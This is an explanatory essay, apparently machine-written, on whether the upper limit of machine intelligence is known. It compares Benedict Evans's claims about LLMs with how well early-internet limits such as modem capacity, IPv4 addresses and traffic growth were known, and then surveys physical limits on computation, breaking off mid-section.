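# Whether the upper limit of machine intelligence is known

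## What it means to say the ceiling is unknown

The ceiling of machine intelligence is the highest capability that a machine could reach under stated conditions. Capability means what a system can do at its best, which may differ from its score on any one test and from its effect on the world. The conditions matter because the best machine that physics allows may be far more capable than the best that present training methods can produce, which may in turn be more capable than anything next year's supply of chips can run. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often say that nobody knows where the ceiling is. Some add that this makes AI different from the early internet, since engineers understood the limits of bandwidth and networks.

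Benedict Evans, a technology analyst and former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, draws this kind of contrast in a slide presentation he reissues twice a year. His claim is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and its competitors.

### How a large language model works

An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text. The network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training software then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. The usual measure of error, the loss, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is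 the probability the network gave the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9. Over trillions of tokens the average loss falls, and the network learns grammar, facts and some ability to work through problems, because all of these help with prediction.

A network that can only continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on example answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems in fields such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result. Developers choose the data and the objective, but they don't write rules for tasks such as translating Dutch or finding a bug. They learn what the model can do by testing it.

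Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A common approximation for the training compute of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text is $6ND$. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. "Scaling" is the industry's word for increasing parameters, training text and compute together, and much of the argument about the ceiling concerns what further scaling would achieve.

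Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Human level means performance about equal to a typical person's across most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is a system far better than people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all of those tasks. Evans and the people he quotes mostly use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually means a machine at human level or at some expert level.

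### The claim and the reason for it

In the November 2025 slides *AI eats the world*, Evans (2025) writes that in the days of the PC, the web and the smartphone, people understood what was physically possible "next year". He is sure that LLMs will improve, but writes that "we don't know how much better this could get". Below this he quotes two views of AGI. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, says the race to AGI is afoot, while Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, thinks AGI needs several more breakthroughs. The next slide lists the industry's platform shifts, the changes every ten or fifteen years in the kind of computing that everyone builds for. Generative AI comes last, with a question mark.

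The word "ceiling" comes from *Benedict Evans's (former a16z partner) Autumn update on AI* (2025), a post on a forum for investment professionals that lists the point as "Unknown Ceiling". The word does not appear on those slides, and it makes the claim slightly bigger. The slide attaches a date ("next year") to its claim about older technologies but none to its claim about LLMs. It could mean that nobody knows how good models will be in twelve months, or that nobody knows how good they could ever become. Evidence against one reading may not count against the other.

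Evans gives no reason in the slides, but Wilson, who heard Evans present them as a keynote, reports one in a March 2026 blog post. In Wilson's paraphrase, people knew the limits of phones and networks, but nobody can really explain why AI models perform so well, so their eventual limits are harder to estimate.

Evans had already given this reason at a customer-service conference in autumn 2024, transcribed in Intercom's *Beyond the AI hype*. He said that no theoretical model explains why LLMs work so well or predicts what would happen if developers made them ten or a hundred times bigger. He added that no such model exists for human intelligence either, so nobody can tell whether LLMs are heading towards it.

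The fullest version is Evans's May 2024 essay *Ways to think about AGI*, which compares LLMs with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had theories of gravity and rocket engines. They could model the pressure in a combustion chamber and calculate the effect of making the rocket 25% bigger, and they knew how far away the moon was. In his view, nobody knows why LLMs work, how big they can get or how far they have to go. LLMs are visibly improving, but nobody can plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and extend a line to the point where they meet.

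The analogy involves two gaps in knowledge. We have no theory of LLMs with which to calculate how far the method will go, and no agreed scale for measuring how far it needs to go, because we also lack a theory of intelligence. The moon stands for AGI, which is a target that a machine might fall short of or go far beyond. Evans considers that general intelligence in software might turn out to be a hundred times more intelligent than a person, much faster but no more intelligent, or useful but only about as clever as a dog.

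If nobody knows why a machine works, it is plausible that nobody knows how capable it can become, but this doesn't necessarily follow. Some limits hold whatever goes on inside the machine. For example, no system can score above 100% on a test or use more electricity than its owners can supply. Whether such a limit is tight enough to be informative is a factual question, and the answer varies from one limit to the next.

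In the May edition of *AI eats the world*, Evans (2026) leaves out the slide about physical limits and does not replace the comparison, but he keeps the uncertainty. One slide gives only two answers to every question about AI: "No-one knows" and to ask what happened the last time everything changed. Near the end, he advises the reader to presume radical uncertainty.

### Whether a limit exists, where it lies and when it will be felt

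"We don't know the limit" can mean at least three things. A person may not know whether there is a limit. They may be sure that one exists but have no idea where it is. Or they may not know whether anyone will reach it during the years they are trying to forecast.

A limit can be known exactly and still be of almost no use to a forecaster. Physicists know that spacecraft cannot exceed the speed of light, and they know its exact value, but it plays no part in planning the next decade of missions because fuel and money run out much sooner. Conversely, a firm that knows how many chips it can buy next year knows something about how large a model it can train next year, even if it has no view on the best model anyone could ever build.

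Evans asserts that a limit exists without saying where it is. Thoresson (2025), in a link-blog post titled *Are better models better?*, quotes an Evans essay of the same title on the mistakes that LLMs make. In the essay, Evans writes that, as far as anyone knows, error rates are a fundamental property of the technology, unlike the slowness of dial-up internet, which broadband fixed. He told the Intercom audience much the same thing, that these systems by definition cannot always give accurate answers, but he also listed better models with lower error rates as one way of managing the problem. These remarks are consistent because an error rate can keep falling for decades without ever reaching zero. Where the floor lies still matters, since a technology that could never do better than one wrong answer in ten would be very different from one that could reach one in ten million.

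The ceiling's position also depends on the conditions. A practical ceiling is the level at which a given method or supply of resources stops giving useful gains, even if a higher level is possible in principle. Most sceptical arguments about LLMs are about this kind of ceiling. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini describes the most common one with another moon analogy, in which building taller and taller towers gets you closer to the moon, but only by so much. This argument leaves open whether something other than a tower could get there, so a person can believe both that LLMs will soon stall and that superintelligence is possible. Evans's remark in the 2024 essay that AGI doesn't appear to violate any law of physics is about whether something rules out AGI altogether, and doesn't help in judging how far LLMs will get.

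### What the limit is a limit on

Suppose a pupil scores 100 out of 100 in an exam, the highest mark possible. She would get the same mark whether she knew just enough to answer every question or was ready for a university course. A harder exam would distinguish the two cases.

Benchmarks often become saturated, meaning that systems score so near the maximum that the scores no longer distinguish them. In his 2025 slides Evans complains that there are dozens of saturated benchmarks to choose from, and he charts the leading models of October 2025 as a percentage of the best score on two popular tests. The axis starts at 90%, and the leaders are very close together. A test that has become too easy would push the scores together however much the models differed on harder work, so the chart alone doesn't show that models are converging on a common level of ability. Scores that level off near a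 test's maximum should be treated as a result of the test's limits until there is evidence that the models themselves have levelled off.

Effect on the world is another separate quantity, and it can lag far behind ability. The same slides cite a Morgan Stanley survey from September 2025 in which about a quarter of chief information officers had put an LLM project into use, while 40% planned nothing until 2026 at the earliest. They also cite a Goldman Sachs survey in which cloud computing, which Evans calls old and boring, still handled only about 30% of large firms' computing work. Similarly slow adoption would limit the economic effect of LLMs whether or not the models were still improving. Evans lists legal worries, security, old systems that are hard to connect to, and error rates among the causes of failed pilot projects. Of these, a better model would most directly help with error rates.

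The economic effect of machines can also keep growing after their ability stops improving. A chart in Evans's 2026 slides shows the number of lift attendants in the United States. The lift manufacturer Otis launched an automatic lift in 1950, and a button replaced the attendant's whole job, though the machine needed almost no intelligence. Evans also says that AI gives a company infinite interns, and asks what a firm would do with a million of them, or with one who worked a million times faster. Neither case requires a cleverer intern than today's. So a low ceiling on ability would not by itself imply a small economic effect, and a disappointing economic effect would be weak evidence of a low ceiling.

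### Why it matters to a forecaster

A small calculation shows what not knowing the ceiling does to a forecast. Suppose that capability had an agreed unit, which it does not, that it starts at 1, and that it roughly doubles each year until it nears a ceiling $K$. A standard curve for growth of this kind is

$$f(t) = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,2^{-t}}$$

where $t$ is the time in years. Take one world in which $K$ is 100 and another in which it is 10,000. After three years capability stands at 7.5 in the low-ceiling world and 8.0 in the other, a gap that any rough measurement would miss. After ten years it stands at 91 and 929. An observer with three years of data has almost nothing to tell the two futures apart, and a straight line on a logarithmic chart fits both. Knowing $K$ would settle the matter. Knowing only that $K$ is at least a million would settle less than it seems to, because it would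 rule out an early plateau from that cause and say nothing about whether money, chips or ideas will run short first.

Evans described two camps of forecasters to the Intercom audience. One expects scaling to slow down, leaving models perhaps ten times better than those of 2024 but not a hundred or a thousand times better. The other expects models to become a hundred or a thousand times better, at which point a single model might replace fifty separate pieces of software. Evans said nobody knows which camp is right. *A Bear Case*, a forum essay written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, takes the first view. It predicts that progress will continue but with steeply diminishing returns, and that it will have less and less to do with models becoming generally smarter. It also holds that no known line of research is enough to reach AGI. Carlini joins neither camp. The current approach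 works and had shown no sign of slowing when he wrote, so it may well carry on, but something could also break or turn out harder than expected. Because he finds no clear limits, he argues for wide margins of error.

Someone can think the ceiling is unknown and still have a best guess about what will happen. In the Farnam Street interview transcript *Benedict Evans*, Evans gives as his base case that AI is the biggest thing since the iPhone, but no bigger than that. He expects that in ten years it will just be software. He also says nobody knows how much better the models could get. His base case is the outcome he thinks most likely, and the actual outcome could be far from it.

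Companies have to decide how much to spend on AI before the question is settled. Evans estimates that the four biggest technology firms spent about 400 billion dollars on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about 700 billion in 2026. In a 2025 slide, he describes their reasoning as a belief that AI keeps getting better with more spending, and asks how much better and how much spending. He quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that under-investing is a much greater risk than over-investing, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying that the very worst case is having built a couple of years too early. Zuckerberg's estimate assumes that demand will catch up with the data centres after a short wait. If models stopped improving before they were good enough for customers to pay for all that capacity, the wait could be much longer.

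## How well the limits of the early internet were known

Evans's contrast holds only if people who worked with PCs, the web and smartphones knew the physical limits of the coming year. Dial-up modems, which most households that went online in the 1990s used, are a good test of this. A modem turned a computer's data into sounds that an ordinary telephone line could carry, and a second modem at the far end turned the sounds back into data. Engineers had a formula for the highest speed such a line could reach.

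### Channel capacity and the telephone line

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published the formula in 1948. It applies to a channel, which is any path that carries a signal from a sender to a receiver. For a channel with random noise spread evenly over its frequencies, it is

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

where $C$ is the capacity in bits per second, $B$ is the bandwidth (the width of the range of frequencies that the channel lets through, in hertz), $S$ is the power of the signal and $N$ is the power of the noise.

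A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. A channel of bandwidth $B$ can carry at most $2B$ independent pulses a second. The sender can give each pulse one of several heights, but noise blurs them. Hackaday's *Grandma's Phone, DSL, and the Copper They Share* (2016) explains that errors start when the receiver can no longer tell one height from another. The receiver can distinguish about $\sqrt{1 + S/N}$ heights, so each pulse carries $\log_2 \sqrt{1+S/N}$ bits, and multiplying by $2B$ gives $C = B \log_2(1+S/N)$. Shannon went further than this sketch and proved that some code makes errors as rare as you like at any rate below $C$, and that no code can do so above it. The theorem doesn't give the code, so engineers knew the limit for decades before they got near it.

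A telephone line passes frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz, so $B$ is 3,100 Hz. On a good line the signal-to-noise ratio is about 35 decibels, which means the signal is $10^{3.5}$, or about 3,162, times as powerful as the noise. $\log_2(3163)$ is 11.63, so $C$ is about 36,000 bits per second (36 kbit/s). In terms of the sketch, that is 6,200 pulses a second with about 56 distinguishable heights. Because capacity depends on the logarithm of the power ratio, doubling the signal's power would add only 3.1 kbit/s.

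The last modems designed for a fully analogue line came close to this limit. Eyuboglu, Brown and colleagues (1996) describe the technology behind V.34, an international standard that allowed up to 33.6 kbit/s.

The maximum speed of a telephone modem was less well known than it appears. *Information Theory in Modem Practice* (Prandoni, 2004) describes repeated and embarrassingly wrong attempts to name it. Some engineers thought nobody would get past 4.8 kbit/s. A later paper mocked them and tentatively put the limit at 19.2 kbit/s. At the end of 1995, ITPro Today's *The Truth About High-Speed Modems* used Shannon's formula to calculate a maximum of about 30 kbit/s, which V.34 modems passed the following year.

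None of these modems exceeded Shannon's limit. Better coding brought them closer to it, and the telephone companies raised it by improving their networks. The formula is exact, but its result depends on the bandwidth and the signal-to-noise ratio, which both varied from line to line. ITPro Today assumed a ratio of 1,000 to 1, or 30 decibels. *An Equalizer Design Technique for the PCM Modem* (Ayanoglu, Dagdeviren and colleagues, 1998) gives typical ranges of 33 to 39 decibels for the ratio and 3 to 3.5 kHz for the bandwidth, which put the capacity between about 33 and 45 kbit/s.

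### How 56k modems got past the limit

By the 1990s most of the telephone network was digital, apart from the copper wire between a home and its local exchange. Equipment at the exchange measured the voltage on the wire 8,000 times a second and rounded each measurement to one of 255 levels, which it recorded in 8 bits. A call therefore travelled through the network at 64,000 bits per second. The rounding does little harm to a voice, but it adds noise to a modem's signal. According to Ayanoglu and colleagues, it was the main source of error when the rest of the route was digital. So the limit of 36 kbit/s was due more to the rounding than to the wire.

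An internet provider, unlike a household, could afford a direct digital connection to the network. Its data reached the customer's exchange as 8-bit codes, and the exchange turned each code into the corresponding voltage, with no rounding along the way. The customer's modem only had to identify which of the 255 levels had arrived. Without the rounding noise, the download limit rose towards the network's own 64 kbit/s. Bell Labs had a working prototype in 1993, and manufacturers began selling modems with a nominal speed of 56 kbit/s in early 1997. Uploads were still rounded, so the first 56k standard left them at 33.6 kbit/s.

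The 36 kbit/s limit still held for a connection with an analogue line at both ends, but the new modems used a different channel. Digital subscriber lines (DSL), the next technology to use the same wires, changed the channel again by sending data at frequencies above those of the voice. Filters and other equipment installed by the telephone companies restrict a call to a narrow band, but Prandoni notes that a pair of copper wires can carry tens of megabits per second. Someone who took 36 kbit/s to be the limit of a home's copper wire would have been wrong by a factor of several hundred.

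The error was much smaller for a forecast of the next year or so. A reader who trusted the 30 kbit/s figure at the end of 1995 would have seen modems nearly twice as fast on sale about fourteen months later. An error of that size would be small for a forecast about AI.

### What engineers could forecast a year ahead

Modem speeds were easy to foresee because manufacturers had to agree on a standard before their modems could communicate with each other. A 1994 trade article, *V.34*, reported that prototypes running at 28.8 kbit/s were already in field tests, months before the standards committee expected to finalise the standard. Most members had considered that speed ambitious when they started work. By the time of the tests, anyone who followed the committee knew roughly how fast the next modems would be.

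The people planning long-distance networks also knew in advance how much each upgrade would increase capacity, because companies had to order equipment and lay cable first. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) traces a series of large upgrades, beginning with those to NSFNET, the publicly funded American network that served as the core of the internet until the mid-1990s. NSFNET opened with links of 56 kilobits per second in 1985, and started moving to 1.5 megabits per second in 1988 and to 45 megabits per second in 1991. Commercial operators later moved to 622 megabits per second and, from 1999, to 2.5 gigabits per second.

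Operators could also increase the capacity of fibre that was already in the ground. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends light of several wavelengths down one fibre, each carrying a separate stream of data, and splits them apart at the far end. Eight wavelengths at 2.5 gigabits per second give a fibre a capacity of 20 gigabits per second. The industry badly misjudged how much of this capacity it would need. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, operators and their suppliers argued around 1990 that they would not need the technique at all, and in 1995 the prevailing view was that eight wavelengths would be enough for the foreseeable future.

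The best-known rule for the speed of home connections is Nielsen's law, which the web usability specialist Jakob Nielsen proposed in 1998. It holds that a high-end user's connection speed grows by 50% a year, or about 57-fold in ten years. CircleID's *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth* (2019) gives the data, which start with a 300-bit-per-second modem that Nielsen used in 1984. He measured growth of 53% a year up to 1998 and 49% a year over the following decade.

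Nielsen's law is based on connections bought by Nielsen himself and other heavy users, so it describes what companies sold and enthusiasts paid for. No physical principle fixes the 50% growth rate. The law was still useful for planning. In the 1998 article, which Usable Web summarises, Nielsen told designers to build pages for a 28.8 kbit/s modem and not to count on high-end speeds until 2003. If the trend ends, the reason may be too little demand for faster connections rather than a physical limit. According to an industry report quoted by Telecompetitor, 100 to 300 megabits per second is adequate for most households, and there is little sign of that changing within ten years.

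### An exact ceiling that did not bind

The internet also had a limit that anyone could calculate exactly. A computer needs an address to exchange data with others, and IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol adopted in 1983, uses 32-bit addresses. There are $2^{32}$, or 4,294,967,296, possible addresses.

Coffman and Odlyzko give about 1,000 connected computers in 1984 and a million in 1992. At that rate, the number would have reached 4.3 billion, the number of possible addresses, in about 2002. Engineers foresaw the shortage and began to hand out addresses in smaller blocks, which wasted fewer of them. They then found a way to share addresses, called network address translation. A router gives each machine in a home or office a private address and puts its own public address on everything they send. It keeps a table of which machine opened each connection, so that replies go to the right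 place. This allows thousands of devices to share one public address.

In 1994 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, estimated that IPv4 addresses would run out between 2005 and 2011. The central registry gave out its last free blocks in February 2011. The forecast was good, but it was a poor guide to the growth of the internet, which continued past 4.3 billion devices. The limit was on the number of different public addresses, and people had assumed that each machine would need its own. Machines were able to share addresses, which made the move to IPv6, the long-term replacement with 128-bit addresses, much less urgent.

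### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

People did far worse at judging how much traffic the internet would carry. In the late 1990s, they usually said that traffic doubled every three months, or every 100 days. Doubling every 100 days means growing more than twelvefold in a year.

Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, put the actual growth at about 100% a year, which is one doubling. Their 2001 chapter gives the figures below for traffic on the main long-distance links, or backbones, of the United States. The last column divides each figure by the one for the year before, using the middle of the range where they give a range:

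| December | Terabytes a month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | not given |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2.0 times |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2 times |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9 times |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0 times |
| 1995 | no estimate | unknown |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 92 times in two years |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2.2 times |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2.0 times |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 2.0 times |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2.1 times |

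The myth had some basis, since traffic grew about ninetyfold in the two years to the end of 1996. But if traffic had continued to double every 100 days after that, the backbones would have carried about 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, over a thousand times the estimate in the table.

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months was easy to check at the time. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* starts with the traffic of late 1994 and doubles it every three months for six years. By the end, each of 500 million users would have had to draw about 1.5 megabits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems with a top speed of 28 kilobits per second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

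The figures up to 1994 are precise because NSFNET measured its own traffic. After commercial operators took over, most kept their numbers private, and CAIDA, an internet measurement group, complained in slides from 2001 that there had been no real data since 1995. The later rows are estimates, and Coffman and Odlyzko count anything from 70% to 150% a year as "doubling". Some networks did publish figures. Traffic from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, grew by 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001. Telstra, the largest Australian operator, reported traffic that almost exactly doubled each year from 1997 to 2000. The consulting firm RHK estimated growth of 200% a year, or threefold, which is higher than the others but still far below twelvefold.

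Network engineers trace the 100-day version to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, then one of the largest backbone operators. Yu (2010), an engineer who had worked at UUNET, recalls in the mailing-list message *off-topic* that O'Dell was talking about the company's own traffic over a limited period. Another operator in the same discussion had seen traffic double about every 9 to 14 months since the mid-1990s, and thought there might have been one short burst of tenfold growth. If Yu remembers correctly, people spent years wrongly applying to the whole internet a claim that had been true of one company for a short time.

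### The overbuilding of fibre

Companies used the claim to justify building fibre networks. Odlyzko reports that James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that the US fibre supply could not meet demand within the next few years. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, repeated it in a book.

Coffman and Odlyzko consider the belief that internet traffic was growing explosively perhaps the greatest factor behind the boom in optical equipment. They attribute the telecoms crash of 2000 to investors realising that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded traffic. By their figures, traffic was still doubling each year, as it had since 1997, so companies could lose fortunes on the internet even as it grew faster than any other communications service.

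After the boom, eWeek's *Bandwidth Blues* reported that executives openly said they were using only a low single-digit percentage of their backbone capacity. That figure probably exaggerates the waste, because customers buy spare capacity to get quick responses. SWITCH, for example, expanded its American link by 165% a year while traffic on it grew by 88%, and its users got better service. Still, the desire for quick responses alone can't easily explain why a network would have over 90% of its capacity idle.

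Users did not always fill a new link as soon as it opened, contrary to another part of the myth. In May 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled its transatlantic capacity and reported brisk use of the new link in a press release, with afternoon levels above 80 of the 90 megabits per second available. Coffman and Odlyzko looked up the daily totals and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. Average weekday use fell from nearly 60% of the link's capacity to about 35%.

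Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, predicted in *InfoWorld* in December 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. He gave several reasons, including too little capacity. There were outages that year, but operators upgraded the backbones and the internet kept growing. In April 1997 Metcalfe blended a copy of the column with some liquid and ate it in front of a conference audience.

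Metcalfe and Crowe both thought demand was about to exceed supply, but they drew opposite conclusions for investors. Metcalfe knew as much about the physics of networks as anyone, but he could not predict from it how much traffic people would send or how quickly operators would respond.

### Websites and what people did with them

Shannon's formula does not limit the number of websites. Matthew Gray, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that followed links across the web and counted the sites it found. It found 130 in June 1993, 623 that December and 10,022 in December 1994, so the number doubled about every three months over those eighteen months. Gray's figure for June 1995 was 23,500, while Netcraft, a British company, found 18,957 sites in its first survey that August. The web had not shrunk, but the two counts used different methods, and nobody had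 a full list to check them against. Netcraft's count passed a million in 1997.

The address limit didn't cap the number of websites either, because one computer with one address can host thousands of them. The number depended on how many people wanted to make one, and in 1993 nobody knew how many would.

The network's uses were even harder to predict. The designers of ARPANET, the military-funded network from which the internet grew, did not originally aim to provide email. An engineer wrote an email program for it in 1971, and by 1973 email made up three quarters of the traffic. By 1995 the web had gone from a novelty to the largest source of traffic. Telephone companies tried several times over four decades to sell video calls, but the public didn't want them.

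Coffman and Odlyzko, who made some of the best measurements of the early internet, argued in 2001 that streaming video was unlikely to dominate data traffic, and criticised earlier experts for assuming it would fill the networks. Video later became most of the internet's traffic. Their forecast of total traffic was much better. In 1998 they expected data to overtake voice on American networks around 2002, and at the end of 2000 this still looked about right. They observe that a service often grows at a steady rate once it has caught on, though nobody can predict which services will catch on. For example, forecasters around 1970 expected the number of modems to grow by 25 to 30% a year, and it seems to have grown at about 30% for most of the next three decades.

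Traffic was also a poor guide to value, so someone with a perfect forecast of bandwidth could still have invested in the wrong industry. American mobile phones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 2000, a small fraction of what the internet's backbones carried, but mobile operators took in about $49 billion that year, roughly twice the revenue from internet connections.

Evans's claim covers only physical limits over the next year, and for the internet it holds up fairly well. Engineers could see most of the coming year's supply in standards, orders and construction, and even the 56k modem, which surprised many of them, beat the expected limit by less than a factor of two. The contrast with AI doesn't extend to how much people would use the internet or what they would use it for, which was about as uncertain then as the uses of AI are now. Much of the coming year's supply of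 AI chips and power is also visible in advance, but no formula converts them into capability the way Shannon's formula converted bandwidth and noise into bits per second.

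## What physics allows a computer to do

Physicists have formulas like Shannon's for the upper limits on how much information a computer can discard with a given amount of energy, how fast it can work, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can communicate. Today's computers are very far from most of these limits, but chip designers already have to work around the speed of light.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

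In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. In a warm room (300 K), the minimum is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains why erasing a bit produces heat. The laws of motion of an isolated system never turn two different states into the same state, so in principle you could work out the system's past from its present. Erasing a bit turns both 0 and 1 into 0, so the information about which it was must end up either in another part of the memory or in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. A NOT gate loses no information because it only swaps 0 and 1, but an AND gate does, because it outputs 0 for three different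 pairs of inputs. John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate $kT \ln 2$ of energy, but Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must do so.

One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, is $10^9$ joules per second. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a gigawatt can power at most about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ bit erasures per second.

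Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, performs 989.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second and draws 700 watts. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) quotes these figures from Nvidia. That is $7.1 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per FLOP, about 250 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. A gigawatt of H100s, ignoring cooling and everything else in the building, would perform about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per second. Nvidia has since released newer chips, but one five times as efficient would still use about 50 million times the minimum.

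The ratio of 250 million exaggerates the waste because a FLOP is a much larger operation than erasing a bit. The two numbers in a FLOP are each many bits long, and a circuit needs many gates to add or multiply them. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. If each transistor discarded one bit per multiplication, Landauer's minimum for the whole operation would be $1.4 \times 10^{-17}$ joules, and the H100 would be about 50,000 times above it. The number of erasures in a FLOP depends on the circuit, though. Two 16-bit numbers go in and one comes out, so a cleverer design might discard only about 16 bits, or none if it kept the inputs.

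### Computing without erasing anything

Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy use for a machine that never discards information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations are enough for any computation. One such operation, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and if the first two are both 1, the gate acts as a NOT on the third. AND and NOT are enough to build any logic circuit.

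A reversible computer accumulates intermediate results that it can't erase. Bennett's solution was to copy out the answer and then run the computation backwards, which returns the working memory to its starting state. The energy for each step comes from a store such as a battery and goes back to it afterwards. According to Lloyd, engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that give off considerably less heat than conventional ones.

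This saving requires more time and memory. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proves that a machine that starts with blank memory can record any number of bits about its surroundings while giving off arbitrarily little heat. But the heat approaches zero only as the machine runs infinitely slowly, and blanking the memory beforehand takes energy. A machine with limited memory must also eventually erase some of it to store anything new, which gives off at least the heat set by Landauer's limit. Correcting errors erases information too. Landauer's limit therefore applies to the information a machine erases per joule, and engineers can reduce the amount it erases by accepting a slower machine with more memory.

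### Limits on speed and memory

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin found a limit on speed that applies to reversible machines too. To perform an operation, a physical system has to move from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this:

$$\Delta t \ge \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E}$$

where $E$ is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. A computer with energy $E$ can therefore perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second, or about $6 \times 10^{33}$ for each joule it contains. Adding more gates doesn't help. If you share the energy among a thousand gates, each of them works a thousand times more slowly.

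Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit, usually quoted as $mc^2/h$, where $m$ is the computer's mass, $c$ is the speed of light and $h$ is $2\pi\hbar$. This is about $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ bits per second per kilogram, a quarter of the Margolus-Levitin figure. Lloyd notes that other physicists criticised Bremermann for misinterpreting the uncertainty principle, so the Margolus-Levitin limit is safer to use.

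A computer's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second. Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer he called the "ultimate laptop". By $E = mc^2$, a kilogram contains $9.0 \times 10^{16}$ joules, so the laptop could perform at most $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. To reach that rate, it would have to use all of its mass for computing. In an ordinary laptop, almost all of the energy is in the mass of its particles and does no computing.

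The number of bits a system can store is the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different states it can be in. Jacob Bekenstein found the most general limit. For a region of radius $R$ containing energy $E$, the number of bits $I$ satisfies

$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, Bekenstein's bound is about $1.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits. Lloyd's estimate for the laptop is far lower, at $2.1 \times 10^{31}$ bits, because he counts only the states available to radiation filling a litre with that much energy. Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's bound, but a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold only $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ bits, or just under five petabytes.

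Lloyd doesn't expect anyone to build the ultimate laptop. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. To avoid overheating, it would have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations, and even then it would need to get rid of $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, about as much power as the Sun gives out. He also considers a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram could perform about $10^{40}$ operations per second. That is still $10^{25}$ times the number of FLOP an H100 performs per second, although each of these operations does less than a FLOP. Getting data in and out would be a serious problem, because reading a memory of $10^{23}$ bits one bit at a time would take thousands of years at a trillion bits per second.

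### Delay inside a large machine

No signal can travel faster than light. The H100's clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and Ho and colleagues point out that light covers 16 centimetres in one tick. A signal needs at least a microsecond, or about 1,800 ticks, to cross a data centre 300 metres long. It needs at least 10 milliseconds, or about 18 million ticks, to travel between two data centres 3,000 kilometres apart.

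How much this delay matters depends on the work. Distant processors can work on independent parts of a job at the same time and compare results at the end, but if each step needs the result of the one before, the machine has to wait for every message. Each token that an LLM writes depends on the earlier ones, so delay limits how fast one copy of the model can write but not how many copies can work side by side. In Lloyd's ultimate laptop, each bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other, so the machine could reach its top speed only on work that divides into a vast number of nearly independent parts.

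### How much better today's chips could get

Long before engineers get near Landauer's minimum, they are likely to run into the limits of CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor), the technology behind almost all processors. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a CMOS chip could become. They split the energy of a FLOP into two parts, for switching transistors and for charging the wires that connect them:

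$$E = Q N_T + C L N V^2$$

In the first term, $Q$ is the energy lost when one transistor switches and $N_T$ is the number that switch per operation. In the second, $N$ wires of average length $L$ and capacitance $C$ per metre charge to a voltage $V$. Current also leaks through transistors that are not switching, but the authors found that this would be negligible in most cases. For each quantity they chose a range of values that an ideal chip might achieve when working with 4-bit numbers:

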